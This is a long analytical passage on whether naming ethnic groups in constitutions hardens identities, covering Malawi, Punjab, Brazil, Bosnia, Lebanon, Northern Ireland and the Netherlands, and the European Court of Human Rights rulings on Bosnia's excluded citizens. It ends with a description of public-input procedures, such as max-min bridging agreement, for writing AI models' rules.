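Posner attributes the difference to the size of the groups. Chewas were 28 percent of Malawi's population and Tumbukas 12 percent, so each was large enough for a politician to build a national following on it. In Zambia they were only 7 and 4 percent, so politicians appealed to both as part of a larger coalition of "Easterners", which made up just over 20 percent of the population. Hastings Banda, who ruled Malawi from 1964 to 1994, cared so much about numbers that he reportedly had a university dismiss a linguist who said that official figures exaggerated how many people spoke Chewa.

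The survey was small and measured attitudes more than behaviour. Few people in either country had married someone from the other group, 6 of 84 in Zambia and 5 of 96 in Malawi. Banda had also discriminated against Tumbukas for decades. Posner replies that this doesn't explain why Banda chose to exploit that division, but the discrimination could still account for some of the hostility.

The study supports critics of named vetoes by showing that the same cultural difference can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the political setting. But it also counts against them, because the division between Chewas and Tumbukas became important in Malawi without any rule that named it. Neither country gave the two groups reserved seats or a veto, and both countries used the same plurality electoral system.

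By Posner's reasoning, Bosnia's three peoples would be useful to politicians under almost any constitution. Even the Croats, the smallest of the three, are a larger share of Bosnia's population than the Tumbukas were of Malawi's. Lebanon's Maronites, Sunnis and Shia are also large enough to be useful. Naming probably matters more for a small community such as the Alawites, whose two guaranteed seats give politicians a reason to court a group they could otherwise ignore.

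Politicians' choices explain only part of the process, because people also have to respond. Robinson (2017), in *The Political Logic of Cultural Revival*, observes that scholars have studied leaders much more than the conditions under which their appeals produce active support or lasting cultural change.

Evidence from colonial Punjab shows that people changed their declared caste in response to a legal category. A 1901 law created a class of "agricultural castes", whose members gained access to land that the government was distributing. Cassan's *Identity based policies and identity manipulation* uses censuses from 1881 to 1921 to compare trends among people with and without a reason to switch. The published version estimates that 7.5 percent of those with an incentive changed their declared caste within 20 years.

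The law thus increased movement between categories, contrary to one claim about freezing, but it also made the categories matter more. The figure also means that more than nine in ten people with something to gain did not switch. Some may not have wanted to, and neighbours or officials may have stopped others. A census can't show whether those who switched came to feel differently about who they were.

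Brazil provides more recent evidence. Its public universities began in 2001 to reserve places for applicants who classified themselves as brown or black, and 37 had done so by 2007. Few Brazilians called themselves *pardo*, the official word for brown. In *How States Make Race*, Bailey, Fialho and Loveman (2018) compared national surveys of city dwellers from 1995 and 2008. Interviewers asked people to describe their race or colour in their own words before offering the official categories.

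Among people who chose *pardo* from the official list, the proportion who had already used the word unprompted rose from 18 to 45 percent. White respondents also became more likely to use the official term, but those who chose *preto*, the official word for black, did not. Black Brazilians with a university education were especially unlikely to describe themselves as *preto*. Bailey and colleagues suggest that they preferred *negro*, the word promoted by the black movement.

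The surveys show a change between two dates but have no comparison group, so something other than quotas could have caused it. *Racial Reclassification and Political Identity Formation* (2021) attributes the wider movement towards black identities to the expansion of education among poorer Brazilians. *Race and color in contemporary Brazil, political opportunism and historical trends* (2024) credits black political mobilisation and rejects the idea that people are merely claiming benefits.

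Brazilian politicians have also moved in the other direction. Of 124 lawmakers who identified as black or mixed-race when they won election in 2018, 43 later changed their registration to white, according to The Brazilian Report (2022). One of them, the former speaker Rodrigo Maia, said the original entry was a mistake. These changes have no obvious explanation in quotas or vetoes.

The evidence from Punjab and Brazil concerns quotas and benefits, which reach individuals directly. A veto in parliament gives ordinary citizens much less reason to change the identity they declare, so it is more likely to affect which politicians have influence than what people write on a form.

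### Bosnia before and after Dayton

People's answers in Bosnia's censuses changed with the official categories long before the war. In 1961, when Yugoslavia had not yet fully recognised Muslims as a nation, 26 percent of Bosnia's population registered as Muslims and 8 percent as Yugoslavs. Recognition came later that decade, and by 1971 the Muslim share had risen to 40 percent and the Yugoslav share had fallen to 1 percent. Many people who had registered as Yugoslavs for lack of a better option had evidently switched to "Muslim". By 1981 the Yugoslav share was back at 8 percent.

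In the last prewar census, in 1991, about 8 percent of Bosnians belonged to none of the three main peoples. By 2013 the figure was under 4 percent, including those who declined to answer. This decline fits the freezing that critics describe, but the breakup of Yugoslavia and the war may also explain it. "Yugoslav" no longer referred to an existing country, and some people who had used the label had left, died or chosen one of the three peoples during the war.

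Election results give even less reason to think ethnic politics began with Dayton. In Bosnia's first multiparty election, in 1990, the main Muslim, Serb and Croat parties won 202 of the 240 seats in parliament. This was more than a year before the war and five years before the present constitution. But the rules already named groups. The republic's presidency had two Muslims, two Serbs, two Croats and one member for everyone else. Ejup Ganić won that last seat as a Yugoslav while standing for the main Muslim party, so politicians were already using the labels strategically.

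Ethnic parties have not won everything since then, either. In 2010 the Social Democratic Party, which seeks votes from all three peoples, tied for the most seats in the state's lower house. But most of its voters were Bosniaks, and its success did not lead to a large party with similar support among Serbs and Croats.

### Votes and protests in Lebanon

Lebanese voters do not always follow the exact categories in the electoral law. The Lebanese Center for Policy Studies (LCPS) studied voting in Beirut 1, an eastern district of the capital that had the country's lowest share of votes for candidates from the voter's own confession. Armenians there voted for Armenian candidates, although the law divides them into an Orthodox and a Catholic confession. Their shared ethnic identity seems to have mattered more than the legal distinction. But all the seats in Beirut 1 belong to Christian confessions,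 so voters who crossed confessional lines were still choosing Christians.

Parties can strengthen these loyalties by campaigning. Parreira and colleagues (2023), in *Ethnic political socialization and university elections*, surveyed students before and after elections at the American University of Beirut and found that party campaigns increased support for leaders from the students' own group. Students at an expensive private university are hardly typical of Lebanon, but the result suggests that parties must keep reinforcing identities, and that a constitution alone may not maintain them.

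A proposed tax on WhatsApp calls set off the protests of October 2019, the biggest challenge to confessional politics since the civil war. Religion Unplugged reported that more than 170,000 people joined hands in a human chain across the country. The size and mix of the crowds are evidence against the claim that Lebanese people can act only as members of a confession.

It is less clear that the protests reflected a lasting change. Many commentators described young people as the vanguard, but Hoffman (2019), in *Breakaway Youth in Lebanon?*, used a 2018 survey of 1,500 Lebanese to question whether the young were breaking with sectarian politics. The survey came a year before the protests, so it can't measure how taking part affected people. But it is a useful check on impressions from the street, because protesters, unlike survey respondents, are self-selected.

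Al-Habbal (2024), in *Protesting sectarianism*, attributes the political system's survival to co-optation, threats, violence and patronage, along with leaders' support from abroad. If that is right, the categories can remain dominant even when many citizens reject them. People's beliefs about themselves would not fully explain such a system, and a veto would be only one of its defences.

### Northern Ireland and the Netherlands

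Northern Ireland is the clearest evidence that people can leave the named categories while the rules stay the same. When the Northern Ireland Life and Times survey asked people in 1998 whether they were unionist, nationalist or neither, about a third said neither. By 2018 half did. The share has since fallen to around two-fifths, partly because arguments over Brexit renewed the dispute about the border. In the Assembly, members registered as Others rose from 8 of 108 in 1998 to 18 of 90 in 2022, despite their weaker position in cross-community votes.

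This shows that labels don't always keep people in their categories. But the number choosing neither might have grown faster without the labels. Many of these people also don't vote, or vote for a unionist or nationalist party anyway. In 2022 Others held 20 percent of the seats, about half the share of the public that chose neither label. The categories have therefore declined much more among the public than in politics.

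The Dutch religious blocs faded more completely. For much of the twentieth century, Catholics and Protestants had their own parties, schools, unions and broadcasters, and their leaders governed by agreement. The three main religious parties won 76 of the 150 seats in the lower house in 1963 but only 48 in 1972, and they later merged into the Christian Democratic party. Power-sharing did not preserve the blocs as religious belief declined across western Europe.

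Arend Lijphart concluded that consociation had declined in the Netherlands and Austria but not in Belgium. He thought the most plausible reason was that ethnic and linguistic divisions need power-sharing for longer than religious and ideological ones do. Stojanović (2019), in *Democracy, ethnoicracy and consociational demoicracy*, puts more weight on building a common national identity. In Austrian polls, the share of citizens who regarded Austrians as a distinct nation rose from 47 percent in 1966 to 80 percent in 1993, after policies such as a "day of the flag" in schools.

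Stojanović argues that consociations either develop a shared identity and no longer need power-sharing, or freeze their divisions and marginalise everyone outside the main groups. Most of the frozen cases have named groups. The Netherlands never reserved seats or vetoes for Catholics or Protestants, and its public funding for religious schools was open to any denomination. The Dutch case is therefore good evidence that sharing power does not always harden identities, but it provides little evidence about the effect of naming groups.

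Belgium only partly supplies the missing contrast between groups with and without named vetoes. Its Catholic, socialist and liberal blocs had no named veto and weakened, while its language groups gained constitutional protection in 1970 and now divide almost the whole party system. But the Christian Democrats had already split along language lines in 1968, and the Liberals and Socialists followed over the next decade. The same conflict divided the parties and produced the constitutional rule, so the rule can't be the only cause of the divisions that followed it.

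### Separating the vetoes from the war

The war is the main alternative to vetoes as an explanation for the strength of ethnic politics in Bosnia. It killed about 100,000 people and displaced around half the population. Many of the displaced never returned, and places that had been mixed now have a large majority from one ethnic group. A party can win there without votes from any other group, so displacement can help ethnic parties even where nobody's sense of identity has changed.

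*How Exposure to Violence Affects Ethnic Voting* (Hadzic, Carlson and Tavits, 2020) compared wartime deaths in Bosnian communities with election results from before and after the war. Ethnic parties did better after the war in communities that had suffered more violence. These communities share a state constitution, so the constitution can't easily explain the difference between them. It could still have raised support for ethnic parties everywhere, an effect that a comparison within Bosnia would miss.

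In Lebanon, by contrast, religious communities had fixed shares of power for more than three decades before the civil war began in 1975. According to a 2019 commentary from the Istituto Affari Internazionali, an Italian research institute, people married and mixed across sects before the war, but political and sectarian rhetoric has since divided them. If so, fixed shares alone did not keep Lebanese people apart. However, the commentary gives no figures for marriages, and people tend to remember life before a war as better than it was.

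Melani Cammett, writing for The Century Foundation, traces political sectarianism in Lebanon to the colonial period but adds that the sectarian parties grew stronger during and after the civil war. Militias gained territory and supporters, and their leaders then entered a government that distributed posts by sect. The war and the power-sharing rules probably reinforced each other, so it is misleading to ask how much each contributed.

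Juon tried to isolate the effect of the rules using surveys across many countries. Juon found a link between long-standing guarantees and ethnic identity, but it disappeared when Juon measured how long people had personally lived under such rules. If the rules themselves hardened identities, longer personal exposure should have had some effect. This is probably the best reason to doubt a strong version of the claim that such rules freeze identities, although the surveys measured how people described themselves and not how much power ethnic parties held.

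A better test would compare places with similar wars and different rules. The border between Rwanda and Burundi is a promising site for a study like Posner's. Hutu and Tutsi live on both sides, and both countries suffered mass ethnic killing in the 1990s, but only Burundi has ethnic quotas. Researchers could ask people in matched villages about voting and marriage across group lines. However, Rwanda's genocide was far deadlier than Burundi's war, and Rwanda's laws against promoting "divisionism" would make honest answers risky.

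Studying one country before and after a change in its rules would avoid having to compare two wars. Such a change could come if Burundi ends its quotas after the Senate's review, or if Lebanon finally elects a lower house without confessional seats. Researchers would need to survey people before the change and, ideally, include a group whose guarantees stayed the same. Bailey and colleagues could study Brazil only because a polling institute had asked people in 1995, six years before the first university quota law, to describe their race in their own words.

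## Citizens outside the named groups: Sejdić and Finci and the later rulings

Bosnia's constitution lets only Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs join the state presidency or the House of Peoples. This exclusion is clear from the text, whereas it may take decades of surveys to establish whether the constitution has hardened anyone's identity. Since 2009 the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against members of the Council of Europe, has repeatedly ruled that the exclusion is discrimination. Its judgments are binding, but the rules were still in force in February 2026. The Court has also rejected two broader complaints, and it has never ruled against a veto.

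### Who the Others are

The Others have little in common. They include Roma, Jews, children of mixed marriages and people who refuse any ethnic label. In the 2013 census they made up 3.7 percent of the population, or about 130,000 people, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025). Their share was 4.6 percent in the Federation and 2.1 percent in Republika Srpska.

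The number of citizens outside the named groups depends on how people choose to identify. Yugoslavia let citizens classify their own ethnicity, with no test of language, religion or descent, and the drafters at Dayton apparently assumed this would continue. Someone with a Serb father and a Croat mother who wants a political career can therefore declare as either and no longer count as outside the groups. In 2005 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that the system forced some people to identify artificially with one of the three peoples.

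Political scientists including Timofey Agarin and Allison McCulloch call the underlying problem "exclusion amid inclusion". A settlement includes the groups that fought by reserving offices for them, which excludes everyone else from those offices. In Bosnia's House of Peoples, every seat is reserved, so Others have none. The exclusion is milder in the state's lower house, where Others can win seats, and in the Federation's upper house, where they have seats but no veto.

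The mediators at Dayton did not include these arrangements in their outline of the agreement, and reportedly accepted them reluctantly because some of the warring parties insisted. They added a clause giving the European Convention on Human Rights priority over "all other law", hoping it would help to phase the arrangements out. Bosnia's Constitutional Court has mostly blocked this use of the clause by holding, in 2006 and again in March 2024, that the Convention does not rank above the constitution itself.

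### The 2009 judgment

The two men who brought *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009) to the European Court of Human Rights had both held senior public posts. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, monitored Roma affairs for the Bosnian mission of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, had headed the state's civil service agency and was Bosnia's ambassador to Switzerland. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Sejdic and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, the Central Election Commission confirmed in writing that both were ineligible to stand for the presidency because of their ethnic origins. The court's 17-judge Grand Chamber heard the case.

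Only a victim of a violation can bring a case to Strasbourg, and neither Sejdić nor Finci had run for the offices in question. The judges still accepted them as victims, because people so active in public life might well consider running. The judges also had to decide whether Bosnia was responsible for a constitution attached to an international treaty. They left open who was responsible for adopting the rules, but held Bosnia responsible for keeping them, since its parliament could amend them.

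The Court judged the two offices under different provisions. Article 14 of the Convention bans discrimination only in the enjoyment of other Convention rights, which include free elections to a legislature. Although voters do not directly elect the members of the House of Peoples, the judges treated it as part of the legislature because no law can pass without its approval. For the presidency, they used Protocol No. 12, an addition to the Convention that bans discrimination in any right under national law. Only 17 states, including Bosnia, had ratified the protocol, and this was the Court's first judgment on it.

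Under both provisions, a state that treats people differently needs an objective and reasonable justification. It must pursue a legitimate aim by proportionate means. The judges apply this test as strictly as possible when the difference in treatment depends on ethnicity.

The judges accepted that the exclusion originally had a legitimate aim, restoring peace. When the rules took effect, the ceasefire was very fragile, and peace required the approval of all three peoples. The judges wrote that this could explain, "without necessarily justifying", the absence of Roma and Jewish representatives from the talks. But they could examine only the period after Bosnia ratified the Convention in 2002. They did not decide whether the aim was still legitimate by then, because they found the exclusion disproportionate in any case.

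The judges relied partly on Bosnia's progress. The former enemies had merged their armed forces, the country had joined NATO's Partnership for Peace and signed an agreement with the European Union, and parliament had amended the constitution for the first time. The judges also noted that preparations were under way to close the international administration, but the High Representative was still in office 16 years later.

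A better argument was that Bosnia could share power without shutting anyone out completely. For example, if the House of Peoples gained three seats for Others, Roma and Jewish politicians could sit in the chamber. Each of the three peoples would keep its five delegates, and three of those could still invoke the vital interest veto. The judges relied on the Venice Commission's opinions to show that less exclusive forms of power-sharing exist, though they did not draft a scheme of this kind.

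When it joined the Council of Europe in 2002, Bosnia also promised to review its electoral law within a year. In its 2008 agreement with the EU, it committed to amending the rules on both offices within one to two years.

The Grand Chamber found a violation by 14 votes to three over the House of Peoples and by 16 to one over the presidency. It rejected Sejdić's further claim that the exclusion was degrading treatment, because the rules were meant to end a war, not to humiliate anyone. Neither man received compensation beyond legal costs.

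The judges repeated an earlier statement that no difference in treatment based exclusively or decisively on ethnic origin can be justified in a modern democracy. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the judgment. Taken literally, it would have decided the case without any discussion of peace or proportionality, and it would threaten reserved seats in many other countries. But the judges also said that states may treat groups differently to correct "factual inequalities", and they weighed Bosnia's reasons. The judgment is easier to defend as a ruling against total exclusion than as a ban on every ethnic rule.

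### The dissenting judges

Judge Ljiljana Mijović, joined by Judge Khanlar Hajiyev, agreed with the majority about the presidency but not about the House of Peoples. Mijović argued that nobody stands for election to that chamber, because other legislatures select its members, so the Court could not find a violation of the right to stand. Her description of the procedure is accurate, but a Roma politician, unlike a Bosniak one, is not eligible for selection.

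Mijović was more persuasive on the state of the country. More than 1.2 million people had not returned to their pre-war homes, some schools still separated children by ethnicity, and most voters had backed nationalist parties in 2006. Mijović thought reform should start with the presidency, which represents the whole state, and go step by step.

Judge Giovanni Bonello dissented on both offices, accusing the majority of ignoring the war and refusing to endorse a court that "sows ideals and harvests massacre". Bonello argued that a distant court is badly placed to decide when a country has recovered from mass killing. The Court had accepted many other limits on electoral rights, including residence requirements and a minimum age of 40 for senators, and Bonello could not see why the risk of civil war was a weaker reason for limiting them.

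But a candidate can reach the age of 40 or move house, while the rule that excluded Sejdić and Finci depended on ethnic affiliation. Bonello also gave no reason to think that a Roma member of the presidency would lead anyone to take up arms. Any danger would come from upsetting the balance between the three peoples, and a reform could keep that balance.

The ECHR Blog, in *Part of Bosnian Constitution* (2010), called the judgment an inevitable step towards the rule of law and hoped that the dissenters' fears would not come true. Bosnia has not returned to war since, but this is weak evidence against Bonello's fears because the country has not opened the offices to citizens outside the named groups.

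### Refusing a label, or living in the wrong entity

Azra Zornić described herself as a citizen of Bosnia and Herzegovina, not as a member of a minority, and would not declare an ethnic affiliation. Since the constitution relies on self-classification, she could have become eligible by calling herself a Bosniak, a Croat or a Serb. In July 2014 the Court nonetheless ruled in her favour on both offices. It added that, 18 years after the war, there could no longer be any reason to keep the rules, and that every citizen should be able to stand for election without ethnic discrimination.

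Adding Roma and Jews to the list of constituent peoples would have helped Sejdić and Finci, but Zornić would still have had to declare herself a member of a group to stand for office. A reform that satisfies all three has to include at least some seats for which candidates need no ethnic label. In 2016 the Court reached the same result for Šlaku, who was of Albanian origin, and rejected the government's argument that he was not active enough in politics to be a victim.

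Even members of the constituent peoples can be excluded from the presidency, because each seat is also tied to an entity. The Bosniak and Croat members must come from the Federation and the Serb member from Republika Srpska. Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniak living in Republika Srpska, could therefore run only if he moved to the Federation. Bosnia's Constitutional Court rejected his complaint in 2006, holding that the restriction was justified "at this moment". The Strasbourg judges disagreed in June 2016, because a Serb living in the same entity could run without moving. In December 2020 they ruled for Svetozar Pudarić, a Serb who was excluded because he lived in the Federation.

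This territorial rule affects more people than the exclusion of the Others. Based on the 2013 census, an estimated 172,000 Bosniaks and 30,000 Croats lived in Republika Srpska, and about 56,000 Serbs lived in the Federation. Together with the 130,000 Others, nearly 390,000 people, or 11 percent of the population, could not stand for the presidency without moving or changing their declared identity. This total includes children, so the number of potential candidates was smaller.

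### Kovačević and the right to vote

All these applicants wanted to stand for office, but Slaven Kovačević complained as a voter. He lived in Sarajevo and advised Željko Komšić, the Croat member of the presidency. As a resident of the Federation, he could vote for a Bosniak or a Croat candidate for the presidency, but not for a Serb from Republika Srpska or for one of the Others. He argued that ethnic and territorial rules kept him from voting for the candidates who best represented his politics.

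In August 2023 a chamber of seven judges found, by six votes to one, that the make-up of both the presidency and the House of Peoples was discriminatory. The ruling went well beyond the earlier cases, because almost any voter in Bosnia could have made a similar complaint. The government's representatives asked the Grand Chamber to rehear the case, and on 25 June 2025 it declared the original application inadmissible for two separate reasons.

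One was Kovačević's conduct. He had accused the Court's president, without evidence, of pressing colleagues to accept the government's request for a rehearing. He had also misled the judges about his background. The government had submitted a page from the Sarajevo City Council's website that listed him as a Croat. Kovačević replied with a newer copy with the ethnicity field blank, and did not mention that the council had deleted the entry six days earlier at his request. The judges considered this deceptive, though they did not object to his keeping his ethnicity private.

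The Grand Chamber's other reason, which matters more for future cases, was that Kovačević had not shown that he was a victim of discrimination. A person who claims discrimination must point to someone in a similar position whom the state treats better. When the judges asked, Kovačević compared himself with voters in Republika Srpska. But those voters cannot vote in the Federation either, and they can vote only for a Serb member of the presidency. He also argued that the rules restricted every voter in the country, which made it harder to show that they treated him worse than others.

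The judges also noted that many European countries tie voters to territorial constituencies. They concluded that Kovačević wanted a different constitution, and that the Convention does not let individuals challenge a law in the abstract. In their view, the chamber's approach would have given almost the whole electorate the right to sue.

Faris Vehabović, the Court's judge from Bosnia, dissented. He argued that if a country banned women from standing for office, it would be absurd to tell voters who wanted to elect a woman that they were not victims. The comparison shows that excluding candidates also harms voters, but it does not fully answer the majority, since all voters in that country would lose the same option. A woman there might reply that men could still elect one of their own and she could not.

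A Roma voter could make the equivalent argument in Bosnia by comparing herself with Bosniak voters in the Federation, who can elect a Bosniak. Kovačević did not, since he insisted that his own ethnicity was irrelevant. The Court has not decided whether it would accept the argument. It might, since in *Pilav* it recognised the applicant as a victim partly because he could not vote for a member of his own community from where he lived. Four of the judges who voted to dismiss Kovačević's application because of his conduct also declined to take a position on whether he was a victim.

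The ruling left the earlier judgments intact. The Grand Chamber repeated that the rules on who may stand for election are discriminatory, and it regretted that Bosnia had still not changed them.

### The three Begić rulings

Zlatan Begić, the law professor and member of parliament whose criticism of entity voting was discussed earlier, does not declare an affiliation with any of the three peoples. The Court published its rulings on his three cases on 3 February 2026. He won the two cases about offices he was barred from holding and lost the one about the veto.

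In *Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that excluding Others from the leadership of the state's lower house was discriminatory. Others can sit in the chamber but cannot become its chair or a deputy chair. Two members nominated Begić for one of these posts in December 2022, but the house never voted on the nomination. The government had argued that the posts carried little power, but if all three agree, the chair and deputies can rescue a bill that fails the first round of entity voting. The rule therefore also kept Others out of that decision.

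*Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina (No. 2)* (2026) is about the Federation's president and two vice-presidents. Each of the three peoples must also hold one of these posts. Eleven delegates from a people's caucus in the Federation's upper house can nominate a candidate. The Others have 11 delegates in total but cannot nominate anyone, even if all of them agree. Three of them put Begić forward in 2023, and the election commission rejected the nomination. Bosnia's Constitutional Court had found this kind of exclusion discriminatory in 2015, and did so again in Begić's case in January 2025. Neither ruling led to change, so the Strasbourg judges held that he was still a victim and found a violation.

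Both judgments became final on 3 May 2026. Begić received 10,000 euros in costs for each case but no damages. The judges also refused to compensate him for the higher salary he would have earned as chair, because the house might not have chosen him even if he had been eligible.

His remaining case, application 34891/21, challenged entity voting. Begić argued that because a minority of members could block laws that most of parliament supported, a vote from the Federation counted for less. He cited blocked bills on Covid-19 and on the denial of genocide. The judges unanimously declared the application inadmissible on 27 January 2026, in a decision also titled *Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026). Begić had not shown that the blocked laws had any specific consequences for him, and the Convention does not guarantee every voter equal influence. As with Kovačević, the judges concluded that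 he was trying to change the constitution rather than protect a right of his own.

| Ruling | Applicant | Subject of the complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sejdić and Finci, 2009 | A Roma man and a Jewish man | Standing for the presidency and House of Peoples | Violation |
| Zornić, 2014 | A citizen who refused an ethnic label | Standing for the same two offices | Violation |
| Šlaku, 2016 | A man of Albanian origin | Standing for the same two offices | Violation |
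| Pilav, 2016 | A Bosniak in Republika Srpska | Standing for the presidency | Violation |
| Pudarić, 2020 | A Serb in the Federation | Standing for the presidency | Violation |
| Kovačević, 2025 | A voter in the Federation | Choice of candidates for the presidency and House of Peoples | Inadmissible |
| Begić, 5067/23, 2026 | A member of parliament from the Others | Leadership of the lower house | Violation |
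| Begić (No. 2), 2026 | The same member | Presidency of the Federation | Violation |
| Begić, 34891/21, 2026 | The same member | Entity voting | Inadmissible |

### Closed offices and vetoes

In every case where the Court found a violation, the rules had barred someone from standing for an office because of ethnicity, or because of ethnicity combined with place of residence. The Court has not held that a group veto breaches the Convention. In 2009 the judges agreed with the government that Bosnia did not have to abandon power-sharing altogether, and that it might be too early for simple majority rule.

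The Court has not approved the vetoes either. In Begić's entity voting case, the judges decided only whether he was a victim and did not consider whether the rule was justified. A politician would therefore be wrong to claim either that the Court has upheld entity voting or that *Sejdić and Finci* requires its abolition.

Bosnia could open the offices to citizens outside the named groups and still keep a veto. In 2005 the Venice Commission proposed abolishing the House of Peoples and moving the vital interest veto to the lower house, where anyone can win a seat. It also wanted vital interests defined strictly and limited mainly to subjects such as language, education and culture. It considered entity voting redundant alongside this veto. It preferred that parliament elect a single president with support from all three peoples.

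Another option is to give the Others seats in the House of Peoples, but drafters would then have to decide whether the Others also get a veto. If they don't, they would be no better protected than in the Federation's upper house. The Court has not ruled on whether that would be discrimination. If they do, one caucus would have to speak for Roma, Jews and people who reject ethnic politics entirely, and these groups may agree on very little.

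Kovačević opposed any reserved seats for the Others because he thought they would deepen ethnic divisions. He proposed, among other things, stripping the House of Peoples of its general power over laws and letting it protect only matters such as language, religion and tradition. His case failed, but that proposal is close to the narrower veto the Venice Commission wanted.

### Do courts endanger peace settlements?

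Christopher McCrudden and Brendan O'Leary made the fullest case against the 2009 judgment in their book *Courts and Consociations* (2013). They compare it with the Court's more cautious 1987 ruling on Belgium, which upheld rules that kept some French-speaking members of parliament off the Flemish regional council because they had taken their oath in French. The judges accepted those rules as part of a wider compromise between the language communities. McCrudden and O'Leary argue that the Court abandoned this caution in *Sejdić and Finci*, and that the judgment could make future wars harder to end. Negotiators would have fewer options, armed groups might reject a guarantee that a court could later remove, and the parties might try to keep human rights courts out of the settlement.

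This argument is more careful than Bonello's because it doesn't depend on Bosnia going back to war. It also doesn't depend on a preference for reserving offices for named groups, since O'Leary generally prefers systems that name no groups.

The organisations that supported Sejdić and Finci in court saw the risks differently. The AIRE Centre, a legal charity, argued that European states had come to accept barring people from standing for election only because of their conduct, never because of innate characteristics. The Open Society Justice Initiative argued that legal distinctions between groups can make tensions worse after an ethnic conflict. The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner made a similar argument in 2023, telling the governments supervising the judgments that the delay in carrying them out was harming relations between Bosnia's communities. Neither claim about relations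 between groups is easy to prove, for the same reasons that it is hard to show that vetoes freeze identities.

McCrudden and O'Leary are probably right that a guarantee loses value if a court can strike it down. But in the 2009 judgment, the court accepted that the exclusion had a legitimate aim when the parties signed, and objected to keeping it for years afterwards. Negotiators can therefore give such a rule an end date or a scheduled review, as Burundi did with its ethnic quotas. They can also reserve only some seats, since an armed group that insists on its own seat may not care whether a Roma politician can hold another.

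The later rulings also make the threat to settlements look smaller than it did in 2013. The Grand Chamber refused to review Bosnia's division into entities in the abstract, and seven judges then turned away the challenge to entity voting. So far, this case law poses little threat to a party's veto. The Court has focused on rules that bar people completely from an office, which are the parts of a settlement hardest to defend as necessary for peace.

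### Why Bosnia has not carried out the judgments

Only parliament can make the main change. The Constitutional Court says that it has no power to rewrite the constitution. The High Representative can impose ordinary laws, but the Strasbourg judges noted in 2009 that his powers do not extend to the state constitution. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the lower house and the approval of the House of Peoples, whose members all hold seats that reform would open to other citizens or abolish.

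Those members can also invoke the vital interest veto against an amendment, since under the constitution the veto covers any proposed decision of parliament. After the 2022 election, the largest Croat party (the HDZ) and the largest Serb party each had enough delegates to invoke the veto alone.

The hardest political dispute is over the Croat seat in the presidency. Because of Komšić's victories, the HDZ demands "legitimate representation", meaning that Croat voters should choose the Croat member.

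The party is concerned because Bosniaks outnumber Croats in the Federation by about three to one. Suppose the Federation has 1,000 voters who match its 2013 population, so that 704 are Bosniaks and 224 are Croats. Each voter can vote in either the Bosniak or the Croat contest, but not both. If 225 Bosniaks vote in the Croat contest and back the same candidate, they can outvote all 224 Croats combined, and 479 Bosniaks are still left to elect the Bosniak member.

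Simply deleting the ethnic labels would make matters worse for the HDZ. Suppose each voter in the Federation had one vote and the two candidates with the most votes won, whatever their background. If the 704 Bosniaks split evenly between two candidates, each would get 352 votes, and a candidate with all 224 Croat votes would lose. Republika Srpska has much less at stake. Its population was 81.5 percent Serb in 2013, so its voters would probably keep electing a Serb if the constitution stopped requiring one.

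The HDZ therefore wants Croat voters protected in any reform that opens the offices. This could produce a stricter ethnic rule than the present one. To ensure that Croats choose the Croat member, the state would have to register voters by ethnicity or give extra weight to areas where most people are Croats. Registration would force every voter to make the choice Zornić faced. Weighting by area would avoid that and let candidates win without declaring an ethnicity, but the parties would have to agree on a map. Bosniak parties and parties that want a non-ethnic state have little reason to accept rules designed to defeat candidates like Komšić.

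Pressure from abroad has not overcome this disagreement. The Office of the High Representative, in *Authorities must end shameful and severe violation of the principle of equality*, reminded politicians of their 2008 commitment to the EU. For several years the EU would not let the agreement containing that commitment take effect until Bosnia made a credible effort to carry out the judgment. EU-mediated talks failed in 2013. The EU then decided to put economic changes first, and the agreement took effect in 2015 without the reform. Another round, with American and European mediators, failed in early 2022. That November the parties forming a new government promised the necessary amendments in their coalition agreement but did not deliver them.

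The Committee of Ministers, in which Council of Europe governments supervise compliance with the Court's judgments, has passed repeated resolutions. In June 2024 it noted that Bosnia had held four general elections under the rules the Court had condemned, and that changing the electoral law alone would not be enough. In March 2025 it asked for an action plan and a working group, and warned that little time remained before the October 2026 election. Eleven months later, the *Begić* judgments extended the Court's findings to more offices.

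The parliament that voters chose in October 2026 faces the same requirements for an amendment and the same dispute over the Croat seat. The offices in Begić's cases may be easier to open, because voters don't elect their holders directly, so there is no dispute over who may vote for a Croat candidate. Opening the posts in the lower house would still require an amendment to the state constitution. The rules for the Federation's presidency are mainly set by the Federation's own constitution, which the High Representative has been able to change, unlike the state constitution.

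## AI procedures that require every group's agreement

In Bosnia, the people who hold a veto can block changes to it. An AI developer who asks the public how a model should behave can choose which groups to recognise, decide how much their dissent counts, and change both before the next survey. Researchers have tested procedures in which one group's opposition can block a proposal that most participants support. One team named demographic groups in advance, such as women and Republicans. Another used software to identify groups from participants' votes.

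### From public votes to a model's rules

In both procedures, a sample of the public suggests how the model should behave and votes on the suggestions. The researchers then select some suggestions, edit them and turn them into rules.

Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is one way to apply such rules. The "constitution" is a list of written principles, one of which might tell the model to choose the most respectful response. A grader model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that fits the principle better. Training on many of these choices makes answers like the chosen ones more likely.

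When the researchers select the suggestions, they can keep a majority bloc from deciding everything by using a score that falls sharply when any one group disagrees. One such score is the lowest level of agreement in any group, and another is the product of all the groups' levels of agreement. Either would work with demographic groups or with groups that software finds.

### Named groups and the least favourable segment

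Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used the lowest level of agreement. They wrote guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts, as part of an OpenAI programme on democratic input. Their score, max-min bridging agreement, ranks each response by its support in the least favourable demographic segment:

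*score = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)*

Each *a* is the share of one segment that agrees with the response. If 80 percent of Democrats, 75 percent of independents and 55 percent of Republicans agree, the response scores 55 percent. More support among Democrats would not raise the score. No minimum score is required, but a response that one segment dislikes ranks lower.

To start each set of guidelines, the team had 250 to 300 Americans answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. Nobody could read every answer, so each person voted on a small fraction and a machine-learning model predicted the remaining votes. A segment's low score could therefore depend partly on predicted votes.

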